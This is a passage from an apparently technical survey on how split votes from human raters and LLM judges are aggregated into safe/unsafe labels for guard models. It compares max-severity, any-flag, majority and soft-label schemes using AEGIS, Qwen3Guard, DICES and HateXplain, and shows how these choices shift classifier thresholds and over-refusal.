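In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) has three language models grade answers to patients' questions from 0 to 5 for six kinds of risky wording, such as dosage instructions and overconfident claims. Doshi averages the three models' grades within each category, then applies a "maximum-severity rule" that takes the highest category average as the answer's overall risk. Doshi uses these scores to compare medical models, not to label training data.

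Doshi does not sum the categories because severity grades are only ranks, so two mild problems do not add up to a grave one. The same objection applies to averaging the judges' grades, which also treats them as quantities. A weakness of taking the maximum across categories is that the least reliable category can decide the result. The judges agreed fairly well on four of Doshi's categories but poorly on mentions of high-risk drugs (0.19) and on overconfidence (0.31), where 1 is perfect agreement.

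*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar choice for AI-generated images. Each rater gave an image separate scores from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and harm to others. The researchers took the greater of the two scores, then used the most common result among about 32 raters, partly because outliers have little effect on it. Women's scores averaged 1.08 for themselves and 1.33 for others, and men's averaged 0.85 and 1.24, so the greater score must often have been a guess about how other people would react.

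Sometimes the rating instructions include the maximum rule. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instructed raters of spoken conversations to prioritize the most severe problem when they found several. The instructions also warned them of a natural tendency to mark borderline content unsafe.

### Unsafe if any part of the conversation is unsafe

A conversation can also take its label from its worst part. If the user asks something harmful and the model refuses, a rater judging the whole exchange may call it unsafe because of the question. Copying that label to each part would then label the refusal unsafe too.

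For AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues had annotators label whole conversations to keep the work manageable. In one sample, a user asks how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught, and the model offers suggestions. The annotators tagged the exchange for illegal weapons and criminal planning. It could have received the same tags even if the model had refused, because of the question alone.

The prompt always gets the conversation's majority label. Ghosh and colleagues reasoned that the prompt in an unsafe conversation was either unsafe itself or of a kind that draws harmful responses, as attempts to trick a model often are. If the conversation is safe, the response is also labelled safe. If it is unsafe, the response goes to a jury of three language models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. Each juror labels the response safe or unsafe and lists any harms it contains. A majority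 vote decides whether the response is safe, and its harm categories include every one that any juror listed. A refusal to help with the bomb can therefore be labelled safe even though its prompt is unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues also added 5,200 refusals written by a model and labelled them all safe.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the correction by training a guard model without it. With the jury's labels, the model's F1 score for judging responses was 0.771 on WildGuard's test set and 0.847 on XSTest. With conversation labels copied to the responses, the scores fell to 0.511 and 0.521, which they describe as chance performance. Scores for judging prompts changed much less, rising on one test set and falling on another. The jury's members were chosen partly by how closely their labels matched WildGuard's, which may have raised the jury-trained model's scores on both test sets. But the gap on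 XSTest is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

Labeling more responses unsafe can weaken a model's training to refuse. If a refusal and a full answer to the bomb question both get an unsafe label, those labels do not train a reward model to score the refusal higher. More unsafe labels therefore don't necessarily lead to more refusals.

The jury corrects only the labels on responses. If a harmless question got a vile answer, the annotators could reasonably call the conversation unsafe, and the question would keep that label. Bad answers were common because most of the responses came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests. A guard model trained on such labels could learn to block some acceptable questions. The 16,880 prompts that annotators saw without a response do not have this problem.

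Other projects separate the request from the response before anyone votes. For *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators read both together but scored only the response. Sun and colleagues first showed workers a reply by itself and, if it passed, showed it to workers again with the preceding message. However, some DICES raters judged the user's words despite their instructions.

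Longer conversations also raise the question of whether an unsafe label should carry over to later turns. In *ProsocialDialog*, a speaker who wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank is labeled "needs caution", then "casual" after admitting the idea was bad. A "needs intervention" label never changes to "casual", because workers were told that a chatbot's replies cannot resolve such a situation.

### When one rater sees what the others miss

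The case for taking the maximum is that one rater may notice a danger the rest overlook. A nurse might recognise that two drugs are lethal together when four other raters see ordinary health advice. The maximum keeps the nurse's grade, which the median would discard.

Some evidence suggests that majorities miss harm. The DICES experts, for example, objected to many conversations that the crowd's majority had passed. Rastogi and colleagues found that experts can miss harm too. A quarter of the images they studied were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the more diverse raters, who noticed bias in particular.

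A lone severe grade can also be a mistake. Someone who has never programmed might misread the Python question and give it a 3, while four programmers give it a 0. These are the same grades as in the nurse's case, so the maximum is also 3.

Whether the maximum is the better rule depends on how often raters miss dangerous prompts and how often they give the top grade to other prompts. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and that each rater recognises a dangerous prompt half the time and gives the top grade to 5 percent of the others. With five raters, the maximum catches 19 of the 20 dangerous prompts but also gives the top grade to about 222 of the 980 others. Requiring a majority at the top grade catches only 10 dangerous prompts, with about one false alarm. If each rater misreads just 0.5 percent of the other prompts, the maximum produces about 24 false alarms, which a developer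 might accept to catch nine more dangerous prompts.

*DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of disability-related harms, offers a rare check on real disagreements, though its raters used safe-or-harmful labels instead of grades. Two raters agreed on 382 pairs of prompts and responses and split on another 143. A further rater judged the split pairs and found 57 harmful and 86 safe, so the lone flag was upheld 40 percent of the time. An any-flag rule would have labelled 40 percent of all the pairs harmful and a unanimous rule 13 percent, compared with 23.6 percent after the extra judgments. Only one more person judged each split pair, and agreement between raters on the task averaged only 0.31, where 0 means chance, so another adjudicator might have upheld a different share.

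## Intermediate grades and whether they count as unsafe

A developer who does not want to settle a split vote can give the item a grade between safe and unsafe. Projects have called this grade "needs caution", "controversial" or "potentially harmful". But a filter must still block a prompt or let it through, and most test sets accept only two answers, so somebody has to decide whether the intermediate grade counts as unsafe. That decision can have the same effect as choosing an aggregation rule.

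Suppose a project with five raters labels an item safe if nobody flags it, unsafe if all five do, and controversial otherwise. The car-thief question, with its flag rate of 30 percent, is labeled controversial in 83.0 percent of panels. Counting controversial items as unsafe is equivalent to the any-flag rule and gives the question an 83.2 percent chance of an unsafe label. Counting them as safe is equivalent to the unanimous rule and reduces that chance to 0.2 percent.

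A project could also reserve the grade for closer votes, such as two or three flags out of five. Then 44.1 percent of panels would call the question controversial. Counting the grade as unsafe would be the same as requiring at least two flags (47.2 percent of panels), and counting it as safe would be the same as requiring at least four (3.1 percent). Neither choice reproduces the majority rule, which requires at least three, because "controversial" covers both two flags and three. Training on the vote share itself preserves that distinction.

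### "Needs caution" in the first AEGIS dataset

Nvidia's first AEGIS dataset, the predecessor of AEGIS2.0, had a "needs caution" category for ambiguous content. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) explain in *AEGIS* that they did not want to label such content unsafe, which would block the user's query. Developers could instead build a defensive system that blocks it or a permissive one that allows it. The category makes up 3,461 of the roughly 26,000 annotations listed by category, or about 13 percent. Annotators could choose it directly, so all the annotators of an item could agree that it needed caution.

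Ghosh and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, on their data. The defensive version learned to treat "needs caution" as unsafe, and the permissive version learned to treat it as safe. On 100 prompts about severe harms, the defensive version flagged all 100 and the permissive version flagged 98.

The choice mattered more on broader test sets. The permissive model had the higher F1 score on OpenAI's moderation test set (0.77 against 0.68) and on ToxicChat, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot (0.68 against 0.64). The defensive model scored higher on AEGIS's own test set (0.85 against 0.76).

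Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked unsafe items above safe ones across all possible cut-offs, where 1 is perfect. The two models scored almost the same, with 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's set, 0.699 and 0.703 on ToxicChat, and 0.941 each on AEGIS. Changing the label for ambiguous items therefore had little effect on how the models ranked items, and seems mainly to have moved the cut-off for calling an item unsafe. Both models were trained from the same guard model on the same dataset, so this is fairly direct evidence that a decision about borderline labels affects the trained classifier. These scores do not show how often a chatbot would refuse.

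The AEGIS test set contains 639 unsafe items, 412 safe ones and 148 ambiguous ones that need caution. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on AEGIS always treat the ambiguous items as unsafe. This raises the unsafe share from 53 to 66 percent and puts a permissive model, which labels those items safe, at a disadvantage. Even if it made no mistakes by its own standard, its F1 score could not exceed 0.90. That penalty of 0.10 is about as large as the gap between the two models.

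### How Qwen3Guard finds controversial items

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba that label prompts and responses as safe, controversial or unsafe. Content is controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or might be judged differently in different applications. The training data contained more than 1.19 million examples. People labelled some of them, and several Qwen models labelled the others, with the team combining the models' outputs by voting. Few of these examples were controversial, so the team needed another way to find controversial examples.

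They had noticed that a classifier's tolerance for borderline items depends on the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data. They used this to build classifiers with opposite leanings:

1. They divided the training data into two equal parts, A and B.
2. On part A, they trained a strict classifier, which tended to answer "unsafe", and a loose one, which tended to answer "safe". The two learned from different mixes of examples.
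3. Both classifiers labelled part B. If they agreed, the item received their shared label. If they conflicted, it became controversial.
4. The team then trained another strict and loose pair on part B and used it to label part A, so that no classifier labelled the examples it had learned from.

The team then split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors. The final guard model learned to predict all three labels.

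A developer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. The strict and loose classifiers in effect form a panel of two raters, so strict mode corresponds to the any-flag rule and loose mode to the unanimous rule. The match is exact only for the classifiers' original labels, because later corrections changed some of them and the finished model makes its own errors.

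A controversial label produced in this way means that the classifier's answer changed with the balance of its training data, not that people disagreed about the item. Human raters may often disagree about such items too, but a classifier's answer can also change over an unfamiliar phrase that no person would find difficult. The car-thief question could plausibly receive this label, because the team's policy lists advice on stealing among its harms. If Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial, a filter would block it in strict mode and let it through in loose mode.

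### The same model under two standards

The Qwen Team tested the effect of the intermediate grade by training a version of the model, with 4 billion parameters, with and without it. These are the F1 scores for classifying prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, with averages calculated from them:

| Test set | No intermediate grade | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
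| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| AEGIS | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Loose mode is far better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and strict mode is far better on AEGIS. The model's three-way predictions are the same in both modes, so this reversal comes entirely from whether the developer counts the intermediate grade as safe or unsafe. The reversal also matches the results for Nvidia's defensive and permissive models on the same three test sets.

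The most likely explanation is that the test sets define "unsafe" differently. The Qwen Team describe AEGIS's policy as stricter and OpenAI's as more permissive, and counting "needs caution" as unsafe probably adds to the difference. WildGuard, a guard model with no intermediate grade, shows the same mismatch, scoring 89.4 on AEGIS and 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation. A guard model can therefore recognise harmful content well and still score low because its policy differs from the test set's. For example, the same model may seem to flag too much content by ToxicChat's standard and too little by AEGIS's.

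The intermediate grade seems to make the model more flexible but not more accurate. Picking the better mode for each test set gives an average of 89.4, compared with 85.8 for the model without the grade. But using either mode throughout gives a slightly lower average than that model's.

The team's main results for English prompts also use the better mode for each test set. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, averages 90.0 this way, compared with 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard model. With one mode throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. A developer can realistically expect the higher figure only if they know in advance which mode suits their policy.

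Strict and loose modes differed less when the model classified responses. The largest gap was 6.8 points, compared with 15.6 for prompts. The Qwen Team suggest that some benchmark creators let borderline prompts through because they expect the model to answer responsibly, whereas others prefer to stop risky prompts before the model sees them. If so, a developer who also checks responses can reasonably use loose mode on prompts. In one experiment that used Qwen3Guard as a training reward, the team rewarded only responses labelled safe and so treated controversial ones like unsafe ones.

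### Five levels from three judges

A scale with only one intermediate grade gives the same label to a nearly unanimous "safe" and a nearly unanimous "unsafe". *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses three intermediate grades in a dataset of about 1.5 million safety judgments on images, requests about those images, and responses. Three guard models rated the requests and responses. Qwen3Guard could answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", while GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 could answer only "safe" or "unsafe".

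A simple majority vote does not always work with these judges. If GuardReasoner-VL flags a request, Llama Guard 4 passes it and Qwen3Guard calls it controversial, the majority depends on whether the developer counts "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

Wang and colleagues kept the full set of answers instead. Three possible answers from one judge and two from each of the others make 12 combinations. They ran the judges on two existing datasets that already had safe-or-unsafe labels and calculated how often items with each combination were unsafe according to those labels. They then grouped combinations with similar rates into five levels, reserving the two outermost levels for unanimous judgments:

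| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe-leaning disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Unsafe-leaning disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Intermediate grades give a developer more information than a majority label would, because an item on which the judges lean towards "safe" is much more likely to be harmful than one that they all pass. However, the rates of harm depend on the two datasets' own labels, and a developer with a looser policy would probably find lower rates.

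Wang and colleagues again had to choose between safe and unsafe when they tested guard models. Most of the outside test sets had binary labels, and to score models on their own test set, they counted "boundary uncertain" and the two levels above it as unsafe. Their set has 4,000 requests and responses, with 800 at each level, so 60 percent count as unsafe. Counting the middle level as safe would have reduced this to 40 percent. The calibration rates do not show which choice is better, since slightly more than half of the requests at the middle level were unsafe, but slightly less than half of the responses were.

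Human judgments supported the general order of the levels but not their exact boundaries. When annotators compared two items one level apart, they judged the higher-level item riskier 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for items at least two levels apart. In a separate check, the dataset's label matched the most common human grade exactly for 52.5 percent of items and was within one level of it for 83.8 percent. Any cutoff between safe and unsafe has to separate two neighbouring levels, which annotators found the hardest to tell apart.

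### Moderate harm and disagreement about harm

Wang and colleagues built their levels from disagreement between judges but treat them as levels of risk, although the two can differ. Raters might all agree that one response is mildly harmful but split between "harmless" and "very dangerous" on another. If harmless is scored as 0 and very dangerous as 1, both responses could average 0.5.

*Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its intermediate grade mainly by content. The paper labels reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering. A trace gets 0 if it is safe, 0.5 ("potentially harmful") if it hints at a harmful method but omits the specifics needed to carry it out, and 1 if it contains details that someone could act on to cause harm. The paper's example of a 0.5 is a trace which says that building a bomb involves getting explosive materials ready.

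Li and colleagues handled disagreement between labellers separately from the 0.5 grade. Three language models labelled each of the 7,000 traces in the training set, and the majority decided its grade. If all three models chose different grades, human experts relabelled the trace. Li and colleagues first trained their guard model on traces with unanimous labels, then used the contested ones as harder examples. A grade of 0.5 can therefore be unanimous or disputed, and the two kinds are used at different stages of training.

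More raters or clearer guidelines may help when raters split because they read a response differently. But when they all agree that the response gives partial information about something harmful, the developer has to decide how much information its policy allows.

A general overview of car thieves' methods, for example, might get 0.5 from every rater. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe permits such an overview. A developer who followed that policy but counted 0.5 as unsafe would be training the model against an acceptable answer. Any resulting refusals would be over-refusals but not a refusal tilt, because the raters agreed. Li and colleagues let the people who use their guard model restrict content with this grade in some applications and allow it in others.

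The distinction is less clear in practice. Li and colleagues also intended the grade to cover ambiguous cases, so it reflects some uncertainty about the label. The Qwen Team call "controversial" a severity level, but they define it by context and disagreement and identified many examples through conflicts between classifiers. Before deciding how to count an intermediate grade, a developer needs to know whether it records severity, ambiguity, dependence on context or disagreement.

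### Loosening the rubric instead

When the raters are language models, a developer can also skip the intermediate grade and make the raters' instructions more lenient. Ideally, this would change only the verdicts on borderline items. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested how far that holds for models that judge the recorded actions of AI agents.

Weng and colleagues gave each judge a strict and a lenient version of a safety policy covering the same six kinds of harm. The strict version used phrases such as "must not" and told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version used phrases such as "should avoid" and told the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Each judge saw 200 records from ASSEBench, a test set in which people had labelled each record under both a strict and a lenient standard. The researchers classed 150 of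 these records as clear because the two human labels matched, and 50 as ambiguous because the labels differed.

| Judge | Clear records with a changed verdict | Ambiguous records with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% |

The change in policy affected the judges' verdicts. Of the 398 that changed, 397 went from unsafe to safe. Asking a judge the same question again produced different answers in at most 6.8 percent of comparisons, so chance explains little of the effect.

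Every judge changed its verdict more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones, though the difference was small for Claude Haiku 4.5. Clear records still accounted for 282 of the 398 changes, partly because there were three times as many of them. People had given each clear record the same label under both standards, so a judge that changed its verdict contradicted the human label under one of the two policies, either by flagging a safe record under the strict policy or by passing an unsafe one under the lenient policy. The human labelling standards did not exactly match the wording of the judges' policies, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to the wording.

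Weng and colleagues also reworded a policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving its exceptions to the front. The rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the normal variation between repeated runs. A developer who rewrites a rubric to make it more lenient may therefore also change some verdicts through the wording alone.

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode is more predictable than rewriting a judge's rubric, because it changes the outcome only for items already labelled controversial. The developer can count those items and read a sample before deciding. After rewriting a rubric, the developer has to rerun the judge to find out which verdicts changed, and in this experiment most of the changes were on records that people had found clear.

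## Soft labels: training on the split itself

A soft label keeps the vote share as a number, such as 0.4 when two of five raters flag a prompt, instead of turning it into a category. Adding raters makes the label more precise but no stricter on average, because the expected vote share equals the flag rate for a panel of any size. The car-thief question, for example, gets an average label of 0.3 from three, five or fifty raters.

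### The loss and its best prediction

A classifier gives each item a score *q* between 0 and 1. During training, a developer usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a label *y* is

L(q) = −[y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q)]

With a hard label, *y* is 0 or 1, so one of the two loss terms disappears. A "safe" label leaves −log(1 − *q*), which keeps falling as *q* approaches 0. Training therefore moves the score towards complete certainty that the item is safe, even if two of five raters objected. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) calls the result false confidence on ambiguous items.

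With a soft label, both terms of the loss remain. The slope of the loss is (q − y) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when the score *q* is below the label *y* and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. For a label of 0.4, the loss is 0.67 at a score of 0.4, 0.98 at 0.1 and 1.42 at 0.9.

If a model can't tell similar prompts apart, its best score for all of them is their average label. Suppose it trains on many prompts like the car-thief question, each with a flag rate of 30 percent and its own panel of five. The best score is 0.30 with soft labels, 0.83 with any-flag labels and 0.16 with majority labels. With panels of eleven, the scores are 0.30, 0.98 and 0.08.

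These scores also mean different things, as Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) explain in *Ex Machina*. A model trained on vote shares predicts the fraction of raters who would flag an item, while one trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most raters would flag it.

### Training on every vote, or on one

A developer can reach the same optimum without calculating vote shares. If *m* of *n* raters flag an item and the model trains on each vote separately, the losses add up to

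−[m × log q + (n − m) × log(1 − q)] = n × L(q), where y = m/n

The factor *n* doesn't change the best score for a single item, but it changes how much each item counts. An item with five votes has five thirds the weight of an item with three. If a project sends doubtful items to extra raters, those items will have more influence on the model. Dividing each vote's loss by the number of votes on its item removes this effect and makes the total equal the soft-label loss.

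Training on one randomly chosen vote per item also gives the right flag rate on average. The vote is a flag with probability *p*, so the expected loss is −[p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)], which is lowest at q = p. But a single vote is noisier than a vote share. For the car-thief question, its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.21, five times that of a five-rater vote share.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this result for any number of categories and test it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had labelled. They measured each model's loss against the full distribution of human labels. When they drew a new vote for each image on every pass through the data, the loss was 0.505, about the same as with soft labels (0.510) and much lower than with majority labels (0.728).

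In a separate set of runs, redrawing the votes less often raised the loss. The loss was 0.503 with a new vote on every pass, 0.546 with a new vote every five passes, 0.605 with one every ten and 0.669 with one every fifty. The model had probably begun to memorise individual votes. A project that collects only one vote per item cannot redraw votes, so its model could have the same problem if it trains for many passes.

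Two methods with the same optimum can still produce different models. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept only five votes per image, training on the votes one at a time in rotation gave a loss of 0.565, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. Training on single votes did better in all twelve such comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The experiment used only images, so it is weak evidence about text.

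### What three raters can show

Three raters can produce only four soft labels (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1). One flag in three is weak evidence about the flag rate, because it is common at very different rates. It happens in 24 percent of panels when *p* is 0.1, 44 percent when *p* is 0.3 and 38 percent when *p* is 0.5. The car-thief question would get a label of 0 from 34 percent of three-rater panels, as if no rater would flag it.

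A simple correction is to add a few imaginary votes, which statisticians call a prior. With *a* imaginary flags and *b* imaginary "safe" votes, the label becomes

(m + a) / (n + a + b)

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, adds one imaginary vote to each item's votes and splits it equally among the categories. For a safe-or-unsafe label, that means half a flag and half a "safe" vote. One flag from three raters then gives 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, and no flags gives 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 instead of 0.

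An evenly divided prior moves every label towards 0.5, which can make a mostly harmless dataset look more dangerous. If the average flag rate is 10 percent, this prior raises the average three-rater label from 0.1 to 0.2. A developer can avoid the increase by dividing the imaginary vote in the same proportion as the dataset's real votes, here 0.1 of a flag and 0.9 of a "safe" vote. An item flagged by one of three raters then gets a label of 0.275, and the average label stays at 0.1.

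The number of raters needed depends on what the model is meant to learn. Kohli trained models on the larger part of DICES, using labels from 3 to 58 raters per conversation. Soft labels from three raters gave 90 percent of the improvement over majority labels that all 58 gave in matching the distribution of votes. For recognising which conversations divided raters, they gave only 62 percent. With twenty raters, the figures were 97 and 90 percent. Kohli describes this test as exploratory, but found a similar pattern in a larger experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

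Adding the same amount of doubt to every majority label did not reproduce the effect of soft labels. In the sentence experiment, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with ordinary majority labels, and at most 0.49 with the uniform adjustment. The training labels need to show which items divided the raters, and a uniform adjustment adds no information about that.

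A project can also get more information from each rater. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected probabilities from people instead of single choices, which gave the best training signal when only one annotator was available. It was unclear whether this was a better use of time than collecting more ordinary votes. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) used annotators' stated confidence to build soft labels from small panels. A rater who is 60 percent sure that the car-thief question is safe would then affect the label differently from one who is certain.

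### Different disagreements with the same label

A soft label records how many raters objected but not why. The nurse who spots a lethal combination of drugs and the rater who misreads the Python question would each produce a label of 0.2 if the other four raters saw no problem. Once a project has reduced the votes to that number, it can't separate mistakes from real differences of view. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend reducing mistakes before the vote, with practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies.

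Careless votes do less damage to a soft label than to an any-flag label. If each rater wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless items, the average soft label for those items is only 0.05. A rater who flags everything is a bigger problem. In a panel of three, one such rater would raise the car-thief question's average label from 0.30 to 0.53.

Averaging also hides disagreement between groups. The "lynching tree" reply from DICES would get a soft label of 0.59, which doesn't show the gap between Black and White raters. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested the effect of averaging on an irony dataset that recorded the raters' gender. A model that predicted the vote distribution matched both men's and women's judgments better than a model trained on majority labels. The gap between the groups did not shrink, because the model gave one distribution per text and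 could not favour either group's view.

### Earlier tests of vote shares and separate annotators

Researchers were comparing vote shares with majority labels well before the current generation of chatbots. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten crowdworkers judge whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. They then trained four kinds of simple text classifier, once on majority labels and once on vote shares. For all four, training on vote shares improved the correlation between the model's scores and the fraction of people who saw an attack, by 7 to 12 points out of 100. It also improved predictions of the majority's verdict, but by less than one point. A comment that six people in ten call an attack probably differs from one that all ten do, but both get the same majority label.

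*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) went further and kept each annotator's votes separate. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. The model had a shared base that processed the text and a separate output, or head, for each annotator, which predicted that person's judgment. The final answer was the majority vote of the 18 predictions. This method had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels.

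Judging from the reported precision and recall, the model trained on majority labels also flagged about a third more posts than the one trained on separate votes. More of its flags were wrong, but it caught 69 percent of the hateful posts, compared with 60 percent for the other model. Keeping the votes separate therefore made this classifier flag less often, even though every objection stayed in the training data.

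Results on emotion detection were mixed, partly because some of the 82 annotators had labelled very few texts. With all 82 included, separate heads did better on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, the heads did better on four. On both tasks, disagreement between the heads usually predicted disagreement between people better than the standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

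Later work has tried to avoid training a head for every person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This gives each part of the model more votes to learn from, and the method outperformed both majority labels and models of individual annotators.

A model may get some of the benefit of soft labels without being trained on them. Bisharat and colleagues used 9,553 Instagram comments that five raters had graded as mild, moderate or severe bullying. All five gave the same grade to only 4.1 percent of the comments. A model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.294 in predicting the split between grades. Dividing its raw output scores by a single number, to make it less confident, reduced the error to 0.182. A slightly more complex correction fitted to the raters' votes reduced it to 0.144. Training on the votes as well reduced it only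 slightly further, to 0.137. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.069, because five votes are a small sample of opinion.

Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting overconfidence, which a developer can do to an existing model with little effort. The models were least accurate on the unanimous comments, because a model trained on soft labels rarely makes near-certain predictions. In a safety filter, the same tendency could lower the scores of prompts that every rater would flag.

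### HateXplain and confidence on disputed posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared all three kinds of training on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social-media posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. One version of BERT, a small language model, learned from the majority labels. Another learned from vote shares, so two votes for hate speech and one for offensive became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate head for each of 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

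The crowdworkers disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6 percent), they split only between hate speech and offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement is concentrated between these two labels. Their significance test supports a slightly different claim, that disagreement was more common when the majority label was offensive (67.9 percent of posts) than when it was hate speech (50.5 percent) or normal (35.5 percent).

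The crowdworkers had also marked the words that justified their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues used these marks to look for careless reading. On the hate/offensive splits, people who chose different labels marked similar words about as often as people who chose the same label. Many of those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently.

| Result on the test set | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
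|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on those splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Training on vote shares did not significantly improve the model's accuracy on disputed posts, but it made the model less confident in its mistakes. Separate heads reduced confidence much further but also reduced accuracy. On disputed posts with an offensive majority, accuracy fell from 45.4 percent with majority labels to 24.5 percent with separate heads.

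The accuracy figures are a poor test of soft labels because they treat the majority label as the right answer. On a two-to-one split, a third of the raters disagree with that answer, and another panel might have reversed it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) criticises this way of scoring models that learn from disagreement and recommends comparing their predictions with the full distribution of votes. Muhumuza and colleagues do not report that comparison.

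Separate heads may have performed weakly because some had little training data. The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas some heads in the HateXplain model learned from as few as 50. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged the heads' probabilities, while Davani and colleagues took a majority vote. Averaging lowers confidence whenever the heads disagree, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that it can obscure minority views.

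They acknowledge other limits. Three votes per post cannot separate a real difference in standards from a misreading, and HateXplain has no information about the annotators' backgrounds. They tested one dataset and one family of models, and present the extension to safety classifiers and reward models as a hypothesis. They believe the remedy is to change how projects collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm and recruiting raters from the communities the posts target.

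The hate/offensive splits would also matter less to a filter that blocks both categories. All three raters called those 405 posts harmful, so the any-flag, majority and unanimous rules would all label them unsafe. The choice of rule could change the label only for the other 545 disputed posts, where one or two of the three raters chose normal.

### The threshold still has to come from somewhere

A developer who trains a filter on soft labels must still choose the minimum score at which it blocks a prompt, and that choice can reproduce any of the counting rules. With five raters, treating every vote share of at least 0.2 as unsafe is the same as the any-flag rule. A threshold of 0.6 gives the majority rule, and a threshold of 1 gives the unanimous rule.

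The same is roughly true of a trained model's scores. If one model learned any-flag labels from five raters perfectly and another learned soft labels perfectly, they would rank prompts in the same order and differ only in where the threshold falls. A threshold of 0.5 on the first model would block the same prompts as a threshold of 0.13 on the second, because an any-flag label is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at a flag rate of 0.13.

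Hard labels make some differences between prompts difficult to learn from limited data. Under the any-flag rule with five raters, a prompt that half of all raters would flag has a 97 percent chance of an unsafe label, and a prompt that 80 percent would flag has a nearly 100 percent chance. A model would need a great many examples to tell them apart. Soft labels average 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.8 for the second, so a developer can later choose a threshold between them without collecting new votes or retraining the model.

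Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 for their Wikipedia classifier because it made missed attacks and false alarms equally common. The classifier then flagged about the same share of comments as the human majority. Of the comments it flagged, 63 percent were attacks, and it caught 63 percent of all attacks. This balance suited their goal of estimating how common attacks were, but a developer worried about missing harm would choose a lower threshold.

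Models with separate heads leave the same decision open. Davani and colleagues found that when most heads predicted that a post was not hateful but many predicted that it was, the post was fairly likely to be hateful. They suggest that a deployed system could flag such posts. A minority of the predicted votes would then be enough to flag a post, much as with a low threshold.

A developer can also use the score without a threshold, for instance as a soft target in preference training. But a filter needs a threshold, which determines whether borderline prompts are blocked. If a model correctly gives the car-thief question a score of 0.30, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. A filter with a threshold of 0.13 blocks it, even though seven in ten raters would have called it safe.

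## Settling split votes by error costs, rater reliability or further review

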